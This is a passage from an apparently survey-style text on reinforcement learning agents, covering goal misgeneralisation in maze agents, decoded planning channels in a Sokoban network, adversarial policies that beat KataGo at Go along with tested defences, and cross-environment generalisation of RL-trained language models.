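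It makes more sense to speak of a goal in the mazes, where the walls are different each time. No fixed sequence of moves leads to the top right corner, and the agent sometimes has to move away from the corner to get there. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave one of the networks a choice between going up and going left, where left was the way towards the goal. It chose left with 96% probability, so it had learned more than a preference for going up. They also found a maze in which a saliency map highlighted the area around the cheese while the agent moved in the opposite direction. These are single examples, but they are consistent with competing attractions to the cheese and the corner.

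One objection is that any behaviour can be described as pursuing a goal. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* points out that, whatever an agent chooses, we can construct a preference ordering that ranks that choice above the alternatives. A goal fitted to past behaviour this way explains nothing unless it also predicts choices that were not used to fit it.

Brown and Young ran that kind of test on 108 agents. Each had learned to find one object, or first one object and then another. The researchers then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects, 100 times per pair, and gave every object a score $s$ such that

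$$P(\text{A over B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B)}}$$

With scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the agent should reach A first 73% of the time. No set of scores can fit an agent that prefers crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted, with 89.73% accuracy, which object the agent would reach more often in each of the remaining pairs. Training hadn't required consistent preferences, because the agents had only seen one object at a time. A ranking of objects does describe how these agents behave, although each training history had only one run and the study didn't look for the scores inside the networks.

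Mini and colleagues describe the cheese network as having several goals that depend on context. Their measurements would fit a single rule equally well, in which the pulls of the cheese and the corner both weaken with distance and the agent follows the stronger pull. The swaps and edits don't distinguish between these descriptions, but they do show that the network represents where the cheese is and that the policy uses this information. This is a more modest claim than saying the network contains a goal, and the evidence supports it better.

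The term "wrong goal" can also mislead, because further training may not simply replace that goal with the right one. When Brown and Young trained agents on a second object, the agents kept much of their attraction to the first object's features, even if the second object did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, such as colour, the agents learned to value that feature more and the new object's other features less. An agent's behaviour in a new maze then depended partly on a reward it had stopped receiving three million steps earlier.

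## A Sokoban network whose planning was partly decoded

Mini and colleagues found channels that tracked the cheese in a maze, but not how the network worked out a route to it. Researchers have learned more about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a walled room. They have identified the channels that store the planned route and the filters that build it. This is probably the strongest evidence that people can understand such networks.

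The player has to push every box onto a target square. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in these studies have four boxes and four targets on a 10 by 10 board, and the outermost squares are walls. During the main network's training, the agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

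### Three layers, three times per move

*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced the network's design, called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. A ConvLSTM is an LSTM whose memory is a stack of grids, which it updates with convolutional filters. The DRC(3,3) version has three ConvLSTM layers and makes three passes, called ticks, through all of them before each move.

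Every layer has 32 channels, and every channel holds one number for each square of the board, so the network's memory amounts to 96 maps of the level. More precisely, each layer keeps two sets of maps, a cell state $c$ and a hidden state $h$, and updates them at each tick:

$$c \leftarrow f \odot c + i \odot j \qquad\qquad h = o \odot \tanh(c)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying two grids square by square, and tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1. Each layer calculates $f$, $i$, $j$ and $o$ by applying 3-by-3 filters to the picture of the board, the output of the layer below and its own previous $h$. After the third tick, fully connected layers turn the last layer's $h$ into action probabilities and a value estimate. The network has about 1.29 million weights, more than three times as many as the CoinRun network.

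The training was model-free, meaning the agent had no built-in model of what its moves would do and no search procedure. Guez and colleagues found that it behaved like a planner anyway. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of unseen levels. It also solved about 5% more of a harder set when they made it stand still for a few steps at the start, which gave it extra computation before its first move.

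The network also generalised well. When trained on only 10,000 levels, it had a generalisation gap of 6.5 percentage points, compared with 33.5 for a smaller version with one layer and one tick. With seven boxes instead of four, its success rate fell by 3.5%, and the smaller version's by 18.5%. As in CoinRun, the larger network overfitted less. But a large stock of learned habits might conceivably produce all of this behaviour without any planning.

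### Reading future moves with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside a DRC(3,3) agent they had trained. They guessed that the agent would store, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never.

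To test the guess, they trained probes, simple classifiers that read a chosen fact out of a network's internal activity. A probe has 32 weights for each of the five values, one for each channel of a layer. For each value, it multiplies the weights by the 32 cell-state numbers at a square and adds up the products. It then picks the value with the highest total. With only 160 weights, a probe can hardly work out a Sokoban route by itself, so a good score means the information is already in the network's activity.

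Because "never" is the right answer for most squares, the researchers scored the probes by macro F1, which counts all five values equally and is 1 for a perfect classifier. According to Bush's plain-language summary, *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, the probes scored above 0.8 for the agent's moves and above 0.86 for box pushes in every layer. Probes given only the picture of the board scored about 0.2 for moves and 0.25 for pushes. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input helped little, so the network stores the information about each square at that square.

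The probes' predictions, drawn on the board as arrows, form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues watched these routes develop from tick to tick. Some grew forwards from a box and others backwards from a target, and several often grew at once. In one level, the arrows first followed a corridor to the nearest target. That route was impossible because the box would have blocked the corridor and the agent could not have got below it to push it up. The arrows then changed to a different route. When the agent had to stand still for five steps, the probes' predictions of its later moves improved over the 15 extra ticks.

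Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, independently found similar plans in another DRC(3,3) agent. They also found that the agent sometimes walked in a circle near the start of a level, although every step lowered its score. Its plan improved faster during these circles than at other times. Forcing the agent to wait for six steps first removed about three quarters of the early circles, so most of them seem to have given it more time to compute.

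### Changing the plan

A probe can read information that the agent never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one, and tried to make the agent take the long one. They took the probe's weights $w_k$ for the value they wanted and added them to the cell state at the relevant square:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

The researchers added the vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for the correct direction to the first square of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Across 200 levels, this worked 90 to 99% of the time for the agent's own path, depending on the layer. For the path of a box, it worked 56% of the time in the first layer and 81% in the third. Random vectors of similar size worked about 30% of the time in most cases, but only 4% for boxes in the third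 layer.

These were hand-made levels, and the effect was weaker on ordinary difficult ones. In the 2024 tests by Taufeeque and colleagues, edits to a box's direction worked in 49% of cases. The figure rose to 82.5% when they tried all three alternative directions, excluding pushes that would obviously trap the box, and counted a case as a success if any of them worked. Even by this more generous measure, edits to the agent's direction worked in only 21% of cases.

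### Channels that store the route

The probes showed what the network stores, but not how it builds a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected the hidden state $h$ of all 96 channels in the 2024 network by hand. They chose $h$ because the network depends on it most. Replacing $c$ with its average at the start of every step cut the solve rate by 21%, while doing the same to $h$ left the network unable to solve any level.

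Many channels can be read directly, without a probe. In a "box right" channel, for example, high activity at a square means that a box on that square will move right. The table lists the groups of channels and, where the paper reports one, an intervention score. This is the percentage of moves on which editing the channels made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen.

| Group | Channels | What the activity stands for | Intervention score |
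|---|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | Direction in which a box will leave the square | 86.3 |
| Agent movement | 10 | Direction in which the agent will leave the square | 53.2 |
| Combined path | 29 | Two or more directions together | – |
| Next action, local | 4 | The next move, marked at the agent's square | 98.9 |
| Next action, pooled | 4 | The next move, copied to every square | 99.7 |
| Objects | 8 | Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | – |
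| No label | 21 | Unknown | – |

Editing the box and agent movement channels together scored 88.1. The two highest scores are weak evidence about planning because those channels sit just before the output, so changing them is close to choosing the move directly. The box channels are more informative. Editing them scored 86.3, slightly above the earlier box probe's 82.5, but the margins of error overlap. The improvement for the agent's movement was much clearer, from 20.7 to 53.2, and the true figure may be higher because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues think the probes did worse because they also gave weight to channels that only vary with the plan.

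Each direction has several channels, partly because one square may appear in the plan twice. If one box will cross a square going right and another will later cross it going down, a short-term channel holds the first push and a long-term channel holds the second. Short-term channels predict moves up to about 10 steps ahead, and long-term ones predict moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. Once the first box has passed, the second push moves into a short-term channel.

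### One route, step by step

Suppose a box stands at row 1, column 1 of an open room, and its target is at row 3, column 3. Two routes are equally short: down twice and then right twice, or the other way round. In simplified form, the network chooses between them like this:

1. Filters that respond to the picture mark the ends of possible routes. The "down" and "right" channels become active at the box's square. "Right" also becomes active at row 3, column 2, because a push to the right from there would land the box on the target, and "down" becomes active at row 2, column 3 for the same reason.
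2. Extension filters lengthen each piece by one square. From the box, "down" spreads to row 2, column 1 and "right" to row 1, column 2. Other filters work backwards from the target, so "right" spreads to row 3, column 1 and "down" to row 1, column 3.
3. The pieces now meet. A box pushed down from row 2, column 1 arrives at row 3, column 1, where "right" is already active. Weaker filters link one direction to another at such corners. Negative values from the target and the walls stop the paths from growing too far.
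4. Both "down" and "right" are active at the box's square, but the box can only go one way. The short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, and the stronger one wins. In this network "down" reinforces itself slightly more than "right" does, which breaks the tie.
5. The agent has to stand above the box to push it down, so another filter copies the "box down" entry one square up into an "agent down" channel. The local next-action channel picks out the entry at the agent's own square, and the pooled channel passes it to the output.
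6. After the push, the new picture shows the box one square lower, and filters that respond to the box and the agent erase the part of the plan that is finished.

In a similar level from the paper, parts of both routes were visible almost at once, and four ticks later the network had settled on "down".

The extension filters also let the network abandon a blocked route. In one level, a path growing backwards from the target went up a passage, turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value at the end of the path. The same filters that had spread positive activity along the path then spread this negative value back towards the last junction, weakening the path there until the other branch replaced it.

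### Checking the account

If this explanation is right, disrupting each part of the mechanism should cause a predictable failure. To test whether the path channels carry the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues set a channel's previous value to zero before every move and let the network recalculate the channel from the current picture. The channel still worked, but it could not carry anything over from earlier moves.

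Doing this to the 59 box, agent and combined path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Doing it to only 37 path channels, chosen at random to match the size of the other group, still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. So the labels identify the channels that matter most for long plans, though the others contribute something.

To test this account of blocked routes, the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, and the network then planned a route straight through the wall. In a wider test, they looked for moments when a planned square next to a negative one suddenly lost more than half its activity. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85% of cases for long-term channels but only 49% for short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. In another level with two equal routes, they removed the filters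 by which "down" and "right" suppress each other, and both routes stayed active.

A stranger prediction was that the network would not always choose the shorter route. Training penalises every step, but nothing in the filters counts squares. A short route normally wins because its two ends meet first. To test this, Taufeeque and colleagues started the network with two partly drawn routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares missing from the longer route and two from the shorter, it chose the shorter.

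This result also bears on whether "planning" is the right word. Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. Pruning blocked routes is a crude kind of evaluation, and the extension filters contain part of a model of the game, since they encode where a push will move a box. But the network doesn't seem to list several complete plans and compare their predicted scores. In the 2024 study, researchers looked for such scores without success, but they had little confidence in this negative result.

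Four more networks, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same kinds of channel and extension filter, and in most of them the directions also suppressed each other. An automatic labelling method found 21 to 28 box channels and 6 to 8 agent channels in each. The disruption and intervention scores come only from the main network.

### Larger boards

The network's convolutional filters work on a grid of any size, so its core can in principle play on larger boards, but its output layers only accept boards of exactly 10 by 10 squares. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced these layers with a readout of 135 weights, which chose the same move as the original about 78% of the time on medium-difficulty levels. With no further training, this version solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger than 10 squares in both directions. It also solved simple zigzag corridors on boards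 up to 15 by 15, but failed on boards of 16 by 16 or larger, however much computing time it had.

This happened because activity in the path channels faded out after 10 to 15 squares on a 40 by 40 board, so the two ends of a route never met. As an invented example, if the filters pass on 80% of the activity at each square, 11% is left after 10 squares and 0.1% after 30. Multiplying the filters' weights by 1.2 raises the share passed on to 96%, which leaves 29% after 30 squares.

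With the weights strengthened by a factor of 1.2, the network solved the zigzag on boards up to 25 by 25. It also solved a winding level on boards up to 40 by 40, up from 20 by 20 before the change. The main text of the 2025 paper gives the factor for the 40 by 40 level as 1.4, but its appendix reports success with 1.2 and shows the 1.4 version stuck in a loop, unable to abandon a wrong route. This may be because the filters strengthen paths too much at 1.4. With the invented numbers, they would pass on 112%, so a path would get stronger as it grew, and a negative value at its end might no longer be enough to prune it.

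The failure on large boards is a form of overfitting, because training made the filters only as strong as a 10 by 10 board required. Unlike in most of the earlier cases, researchers could see the cause inside the network and correct it without retraining. The correction was fairly blunt, because it scaled all the filters that update the hidden state. Scaling only those of the path channels worked less well. The successes are on a few hand-made designs, so they don't show how often the stronger network would solve large levels in general.

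### What is still unexplained

Of the 96 channels, 21 have no label and another 29 combine several directions, so units with several roles occur here too. The labels also fit only roughly. Taufeeque and colleagues predicted each channel's activity from the visible objects and future moves. The predictions' correlation with the real activity averaged 0.66 for box channels and 0.48 for combined channels, the latter not far above the 0.40 for unlabelled channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple method ignored discarded plans and gradual changes in strength.

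The neat forward and backward patterns appear when the researchers average many filters, but most individual filters are shifted or have an extra square or two. No one can yet explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another. Moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no apparent reason.

Sokoban also suits this kind of analysis unusually well. Each position in the network corresponds to a square of the board, and a push affects only neighbouring squares, which a 3 by 3 filter can cover. Bush argues in the summary that this match helped the agent learn to plan. It also helped people find the plan, because they knew where in the network to look for information about each square. The agents trained on hundreds of thousands of varied levels, which fits the diversity hypothesis from the CoinRun work, but nobody has checked whether a DRC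 trained on a few hundred levels would be harder to interpret.

### Planning in other agents

Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a DRC agent that played a simplified Pac-Man, and in a Sokoban agent that used an ordinary deep convolutional network. *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* describes planning-like behaviour in recurrent agents that forage for food in a large arena they can only partly see. None of this work explains the agents at the level of individual filters.

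Some of this work may soon be automated. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents without web access a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it planned. The team recovered an average of 8.3 of 11 findings from Bush and colleagues. It was better at finding probes than at interventions, and it missed that routes grow from both ends. The original paper may have been in the underlying models' training data, but the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings under other research systems, so memory alone is unlikely to explain the result.

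The closest parallel is in chess. Leela Chess Zero is a strong chess program that normally searches through many lines of play. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network that suggests its moves, without the search. On difficult puzzles that the network solved, a probe could predict the player's second move with 92% accuracy. Disrupting the activity at that move's destination square reduced the network's preference for the correct first move by about as much as a fall in probability from 50% to 13%. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the effect depended heavily on the type of position. Neither study worked out the algorithm the network uses to look ahead.

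In chess, the network doesn't always play the winning move it has found. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different one. These puzzles also showed signs of look-ahead. The winning move was often a sacrifice, and the last layers usually replaced it with a quieter move. Pushing the network's activity away from safe play recovered 71.7% of the lost solutions. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 it had previously solved.

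## Go programs beaten by unfamiliar play

Many of the agents described so far were small or had trained only briefly, so their failures might disappear with a bigger network and more training. KataGo, which plays the board game Go, is a good test of this. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked a version that had learned from about 57 million games and played far better than any human. Its network has about 47 million weights, some 130 times as many as the CoinRun network. They trained an opponent that won over 97% of its games against KataGo but lost to a beginner.

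### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures an opponent's group by filling its last liberty. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

KataGo learned by self-play (playing against itself). Its network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Before each move, the program uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search, and that with more than 128 visits per move it plays better than any human.

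Their opponent, which they call an adversary, learned in much the same way, but from games against a frozen copy of KataGo that did not change. The adversary had no access to KataGo's weights. It could run KataGo's network on any position, though, and its search used this to predict KataGo's replies. On its own turns, the search explored the move $c$ with the highest value of

$$\bar V(c) + \alpha\,\hat\pi(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{S-1}}{1+S(c)}$$

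Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average win estimate over the positions explored after move $c$, and $\hat\pi(c)$ is the probability the adversary gives that move. $S(c)$ is the number of positions explored after $c$, $S$ is the number explored from the current position onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term is larger for moves that have looked good so far, and the second is larger for moves the search has seldom tried.

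An untrained network would lose every game against a champion and learn little. The adversary therefore started by playing early versions of KataGo without search and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting KataGo to pass while behind on points. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games.

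They trained a second adversary against this patched version, and it exploited a different weakness. The table shows its results against the unpatched KataGo. The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout.

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits can take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions where it had missed its last chance to win, and it still chose a losing move every time. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

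### The ring that KataGo misjudges

The adversary wins by capturing a large group of KataGo's stones that forms a ring. In a typical game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that a good player would consider lost. KataGo surrounded it with stones that joined into a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly built a second wall around the ring.

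KataGo could have saved its ring of stones until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the ring. In many games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning stayed above 99% until one move before the capture.

The adversary is a poor player in general. A member of the team who was new to Go beat it as both Black and White, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, where it ranked as a novice. Its search modelled these opponents as KataGo, which may have lost it some games, but Wang and colleagues doubt that this made much difference.

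Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and used the same plan without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on KGS, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose. So the adversary's wins do not depend on an exact sequence of moves, and the weakness is simple enough for a person to learn and exploit.

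### Why self-play did not correct the mistake

Self-play can miss this weakness even though each player is trying to beat the other, because both use the same network. If the network rates a ring of stones as safe, neither player is likely to spend a hundred moves surrounding one, so the games rarely show that the rating is wrong. As in Atari, the agent's behaviour determines what data it learns from.

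KataGo's developer gave a similar explanation in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a 2024 summary of later work on these attacks. Rings are rare in self-play, and what the network learns from ordinary fights between large groups does not carry over to them well enough. Rings also vary in size, liberties and the groups inside and around them, so a few examples do not cover all cases.

Before the adversary settled on rings during training, it won by capturing large groups that were short of liberties, most of which were not rings. An early version of KataGo lost to this attack less often than its stronger successors did. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early version also failed to detect the threat. It made many unnecessary defensive moves, as beginners do, and some of them happened to save the large group. Stronger players skip such moves because they usually waste a turn.

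### Average and worst-case performance

CoinRun test scores are averages over randomly generated levels. An adversary measures something else, because it looks for the situations in which the agent does worst. If $w(\pi,\nu)$ is the chance that program $\pi$ beats opponent $\nu$, the two measures are

$$\text{average} = \mathbb{E}_{\nu \sim D}\,[w(\pi,\nu)] \qquad\qquad \text{worst case} = \min_{\nu \in N} w(\pi,\nu)$$

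where $D$ is the usual mixture of opponents and $N$ is the set of all opponents allowed. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo always loses that game. Its average win rate falls by at most 0.01 percentage points, which no normal test would detect. An opponent that can produce the ring in every game will win nearly every game.

KataGo's losses show that good average performance, even at its level, does not guarantee good performance in the worst case. They don't show that it generalises badly to ordinary new positions. If an adversary finds no weakness in a program, that doesn't show the program has none, because the adversary may have searched badly.

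*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports how much computing power a successful attack takes and sets a standard based on human skill. A program fails the standard if a person of ordinary skill could take over at certain moments and reliably do much better, so losing to a stronger player is not enough to fail. KataGo fails because an amateur could save its ring of stones by capturing the small group inside it.

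### Three defences

Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, each against newly trained adversaries.

The first defense came from KataGo's developer, who in December 2022 began having a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, start from positions that contained rings. By May 2023, the original adversary could no longer win when KataGo used a moderate amount of search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo, from December 2023 and May 2024.

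The second defence ran for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo trained on a mixture of self-play and games against the latest adversary, and then a new adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a transformer, which uses attention to directly combine information from distant parts of the board.

The table shows how often the new adversaries won. The last column compares the total compute used to train each adversary with that used to train the program it attacked.

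| Defence | Attack | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, December 2023 | "Gift" | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 | Ring | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained in the last round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
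| Transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% | 467% |

The 467% is high mainly because the transformer had trained for only a short time, and the figure includes the compute used to train the original adversary. Adapting that adversary to the transformer took about 73% as much compute as training the transformer.

KataGo quickly learned to resist any particular adversary. After its developer added positions from the December 2023 attacks to its training, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. But a new ring adversary then beat the improved version. To a person, the new rings look much like the old ones, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against them all. KataGo seems to have learned to defend against particular kinds of ring without learning a rule that covers all of them.

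The nine rounds made attacks take more computing power but did not stop them. In total, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to resist them, which limited the number of rounds. A failed attack can also be misleading. KataGo looked safe in rounds 5, 6 and 8 because the adversaries from those rounds did badly, but the final adversary beat all three versions.

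In the gift attack, which involves no ring, KataGo gives away two stones to capture one back, but the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position, prevents the recapture. As a result, an adversary group that had seemed lost survives. KataGo's developer explained in the comment that the choice of superko rule makes no difference in more than 99.9% of positions, and that the same shape is usually harmless. Changing the rule setting in the positions used for the attack did not change the network's predictions. The network had apparently learned to ignore the rule, which almost always works. The mistake shows up within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudged rings.

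### Is convolution to blame?

Before the transformer experiment, it was reasonable to suspect that convolution caused the weakness. Each filter covers only a small patch of the board, so information about a large group has to spread layer by layer. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that information travels around a ring without any sign that it has returned to its starting point. The network would then count the same liberties repeatedly and judge the ring to be safer than it is. A commenter on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the original attack, also asked whether convolution was the cause, since all the programs known to be vulnerable used it.

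The transformer learned only from its own games, so it could not have copied the mistake from KataGo. It reached roughly the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals. Yet the original adversary, which loses to beginners and had never played the transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits.

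Tseng and colleagues found the same misjudgement in a position they built on an 11 by 11 board. The position contained a ring, and Black was winning, but at 512 search visits the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

This rules out convolution as a necessary cause. The writer Gwern, who had suspected convolution, conceded this in the discussion of *Beyond the Board*. The choice of network may still matter, since the transformer seemed slightly less vulnerable than a convolutional network of the same strength, and another group's hybrid of the two designs did better on ring positions but was still vulnerable. The transformer had only 16 layers, so a much deeper one might do better.

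Tseng and colleagues think self-play is the most likely remaining cause. In their experiment, both the transformer and a convolutional network trained for comparison became more vulnerable to the original adversary as they grew stronger. But no one has trained an equally strong program without self-play to see whether it makes the same mistake.

### Has anyone found the error inside the network?

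Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete ring of stones and the other with a broken ring. In layer 26 of KataGo's network, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board. The same channels differed when they compared the original KataGo with a version trained on ring positions. When the ring was broken in both positions, the channels showed nothing unusual.

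This makes the channels a good place to look for the error, but it may start earlier, because the two versions of KataGo began to differ in earlier layers. Wang and colleagues did not test whether changing the channels' activity would change the judgement. One way to do so would be to copy the channels' values from the broken-ring position into the ring position. If this corrected the win estimate, the channels would at least carry the error. Researchers have used such interventions to work out how a Sokoban network plans, but no one seems to have published a comparable explanation of KataGo's mistake. Wu's idea about repeated counting also remains untested.

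### Where the problem stands

No one seems to have published a top-level Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or finding attacks that need less compute so that a program can train against many more of them. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such attack, MADRID, which searches for varied situations where an agent fails, without having to train an adversary.

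How reliable a network appears depends heavily on how well a test searches for failures. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested networks that had learned to continue chess games, without reinforcement learning, by trying to provoke illegal moves. An adversary that steered directly towards an illegal move was always the most successful, usually by a wide margin. Another did about as well as random moves, so testing with it alone would have made the networks seem much more reliable.

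KataGo remains a useful guide to ordinary games. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's predictions of who will control each point to measure the tension in a position. The results barely changed when KataGo searched ten times as much, but that check used KataGo's games against itself, where rings of stones seldom appear.

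## Language models trained by reinforcement learning

Most of the agents discussed so far started with random weights and learned everything from one game. A language model has already learned a lot when reinforcement learning begins, because it was first trained to predict the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. Developers then use reinforcement learning to make the model better at tasks such as solving maths problems, writing code or buying things on a website.

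The policy here is the language model, which observes the text so far and acts by writing more. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the model wrote some reasoning and then a command, such as a search or a click. The environment returned text, and the exchange repeated until the task was finished or the model ran out of turns.

They used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value function. The model attempts the same task several times, eight in this study, and the program compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the rest of the group:

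$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_8)}$$

Suppose two of eight attempts at a task succeed and receive a reward of 1, while the other six fail and receive 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable, with a clip like PPO's to limit the change. If all eight attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the task.

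### Trained in one environment, tested in five

Xi and colleagues used five text environments. In WebShop the model buys a product that matches a description, and in SearchQA it answers questions using a search engine. In TextCraft it crafts Minecraft items, in ALFWorld it does household chores, and in BabyAI it finds and moves objects on a grid. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models, with about 3 billion and 7 billion weights, in one environment at a time and then tested them in all five.

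The table gives the 7B model's average scores out of 100.

| Trained in | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of them | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

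The 7B model gained an average of 41.5 points in the environment where it trained and 3.44 in the other four. For the 3B model, the gains were 50.7 and 3.32. Skill carried over much better between tasks in the same environment. When the 7B model trained only on the easier half of WebShop's tasks, its score on the harder ones rose from 17.4 to 77.5.

Results vary widely around these small averages. On average, training in another environment raised the 7B model's score by over 10 points on BabyAI, left it unchanged on SearchQA, and lowered it slightly on ALFWorld. Xi and colleagues point out that ALFWorld answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", which gives a model new to the environment little information. Of the 40 combinations of model, training environment and new environment, 28 show a gain and 12 a loss.

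Some of the gains plausibly came from better search queries. Before training, the model tended to paste WebShop's whole instruction into the search bar, which returned many irrelevant products. After training in SearchQA, it searched for the key details instead, and its WebShop score rose by 18.5 points.

The worst loss came after training in BabyAI, when the 7B model's WebShop score fell from 28.6 to 10.3. BabyAI lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on the list, which the other environments don't provide. That would be a shortcut much like the ones in Atari. But the 3B model's WebShop score rose from 15.3 to 28.4 after the same training, so dependence on the list can't fully explain the loss. Training a model in BabyAI without the list would test the explanation directly.

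Training in a second environment mostly improved the model's score in that environment. A 7B model trained in WebShop and then in TextCraft scored 86.3 in WebShop and 82.5 in TextCraft, about as well as two separately trained models. Training in five environments in sequence worked about as well as training in a random mixture of them. The earlier pattern persisted in environments that the model had not trained in. Training in BabyAI after TextCraft lowered the WebShop score from 38.3 to 23.0.

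These are two fairly small models from one family, trained with one algorithm. Leading developers train on a much wider range of tasks. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel describes them as betting that training on millions of checkable tasks across thousands of environments will produce general problem-solving skill. A study of five environments can't show whether that works.

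### What pretraining changes

A CoinRun agent would probably do no better than random play at a different game. But the 7B model scored 67 on BabyAI before any training in these environments, because it had already learned from pretraining what a red ball is and how to follow an instruction. A trained model's score in a new environment therefore reflects both what it learned from text and what it learned from reward. To separate the two, researchers have to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning, as Xi and colleagues did.

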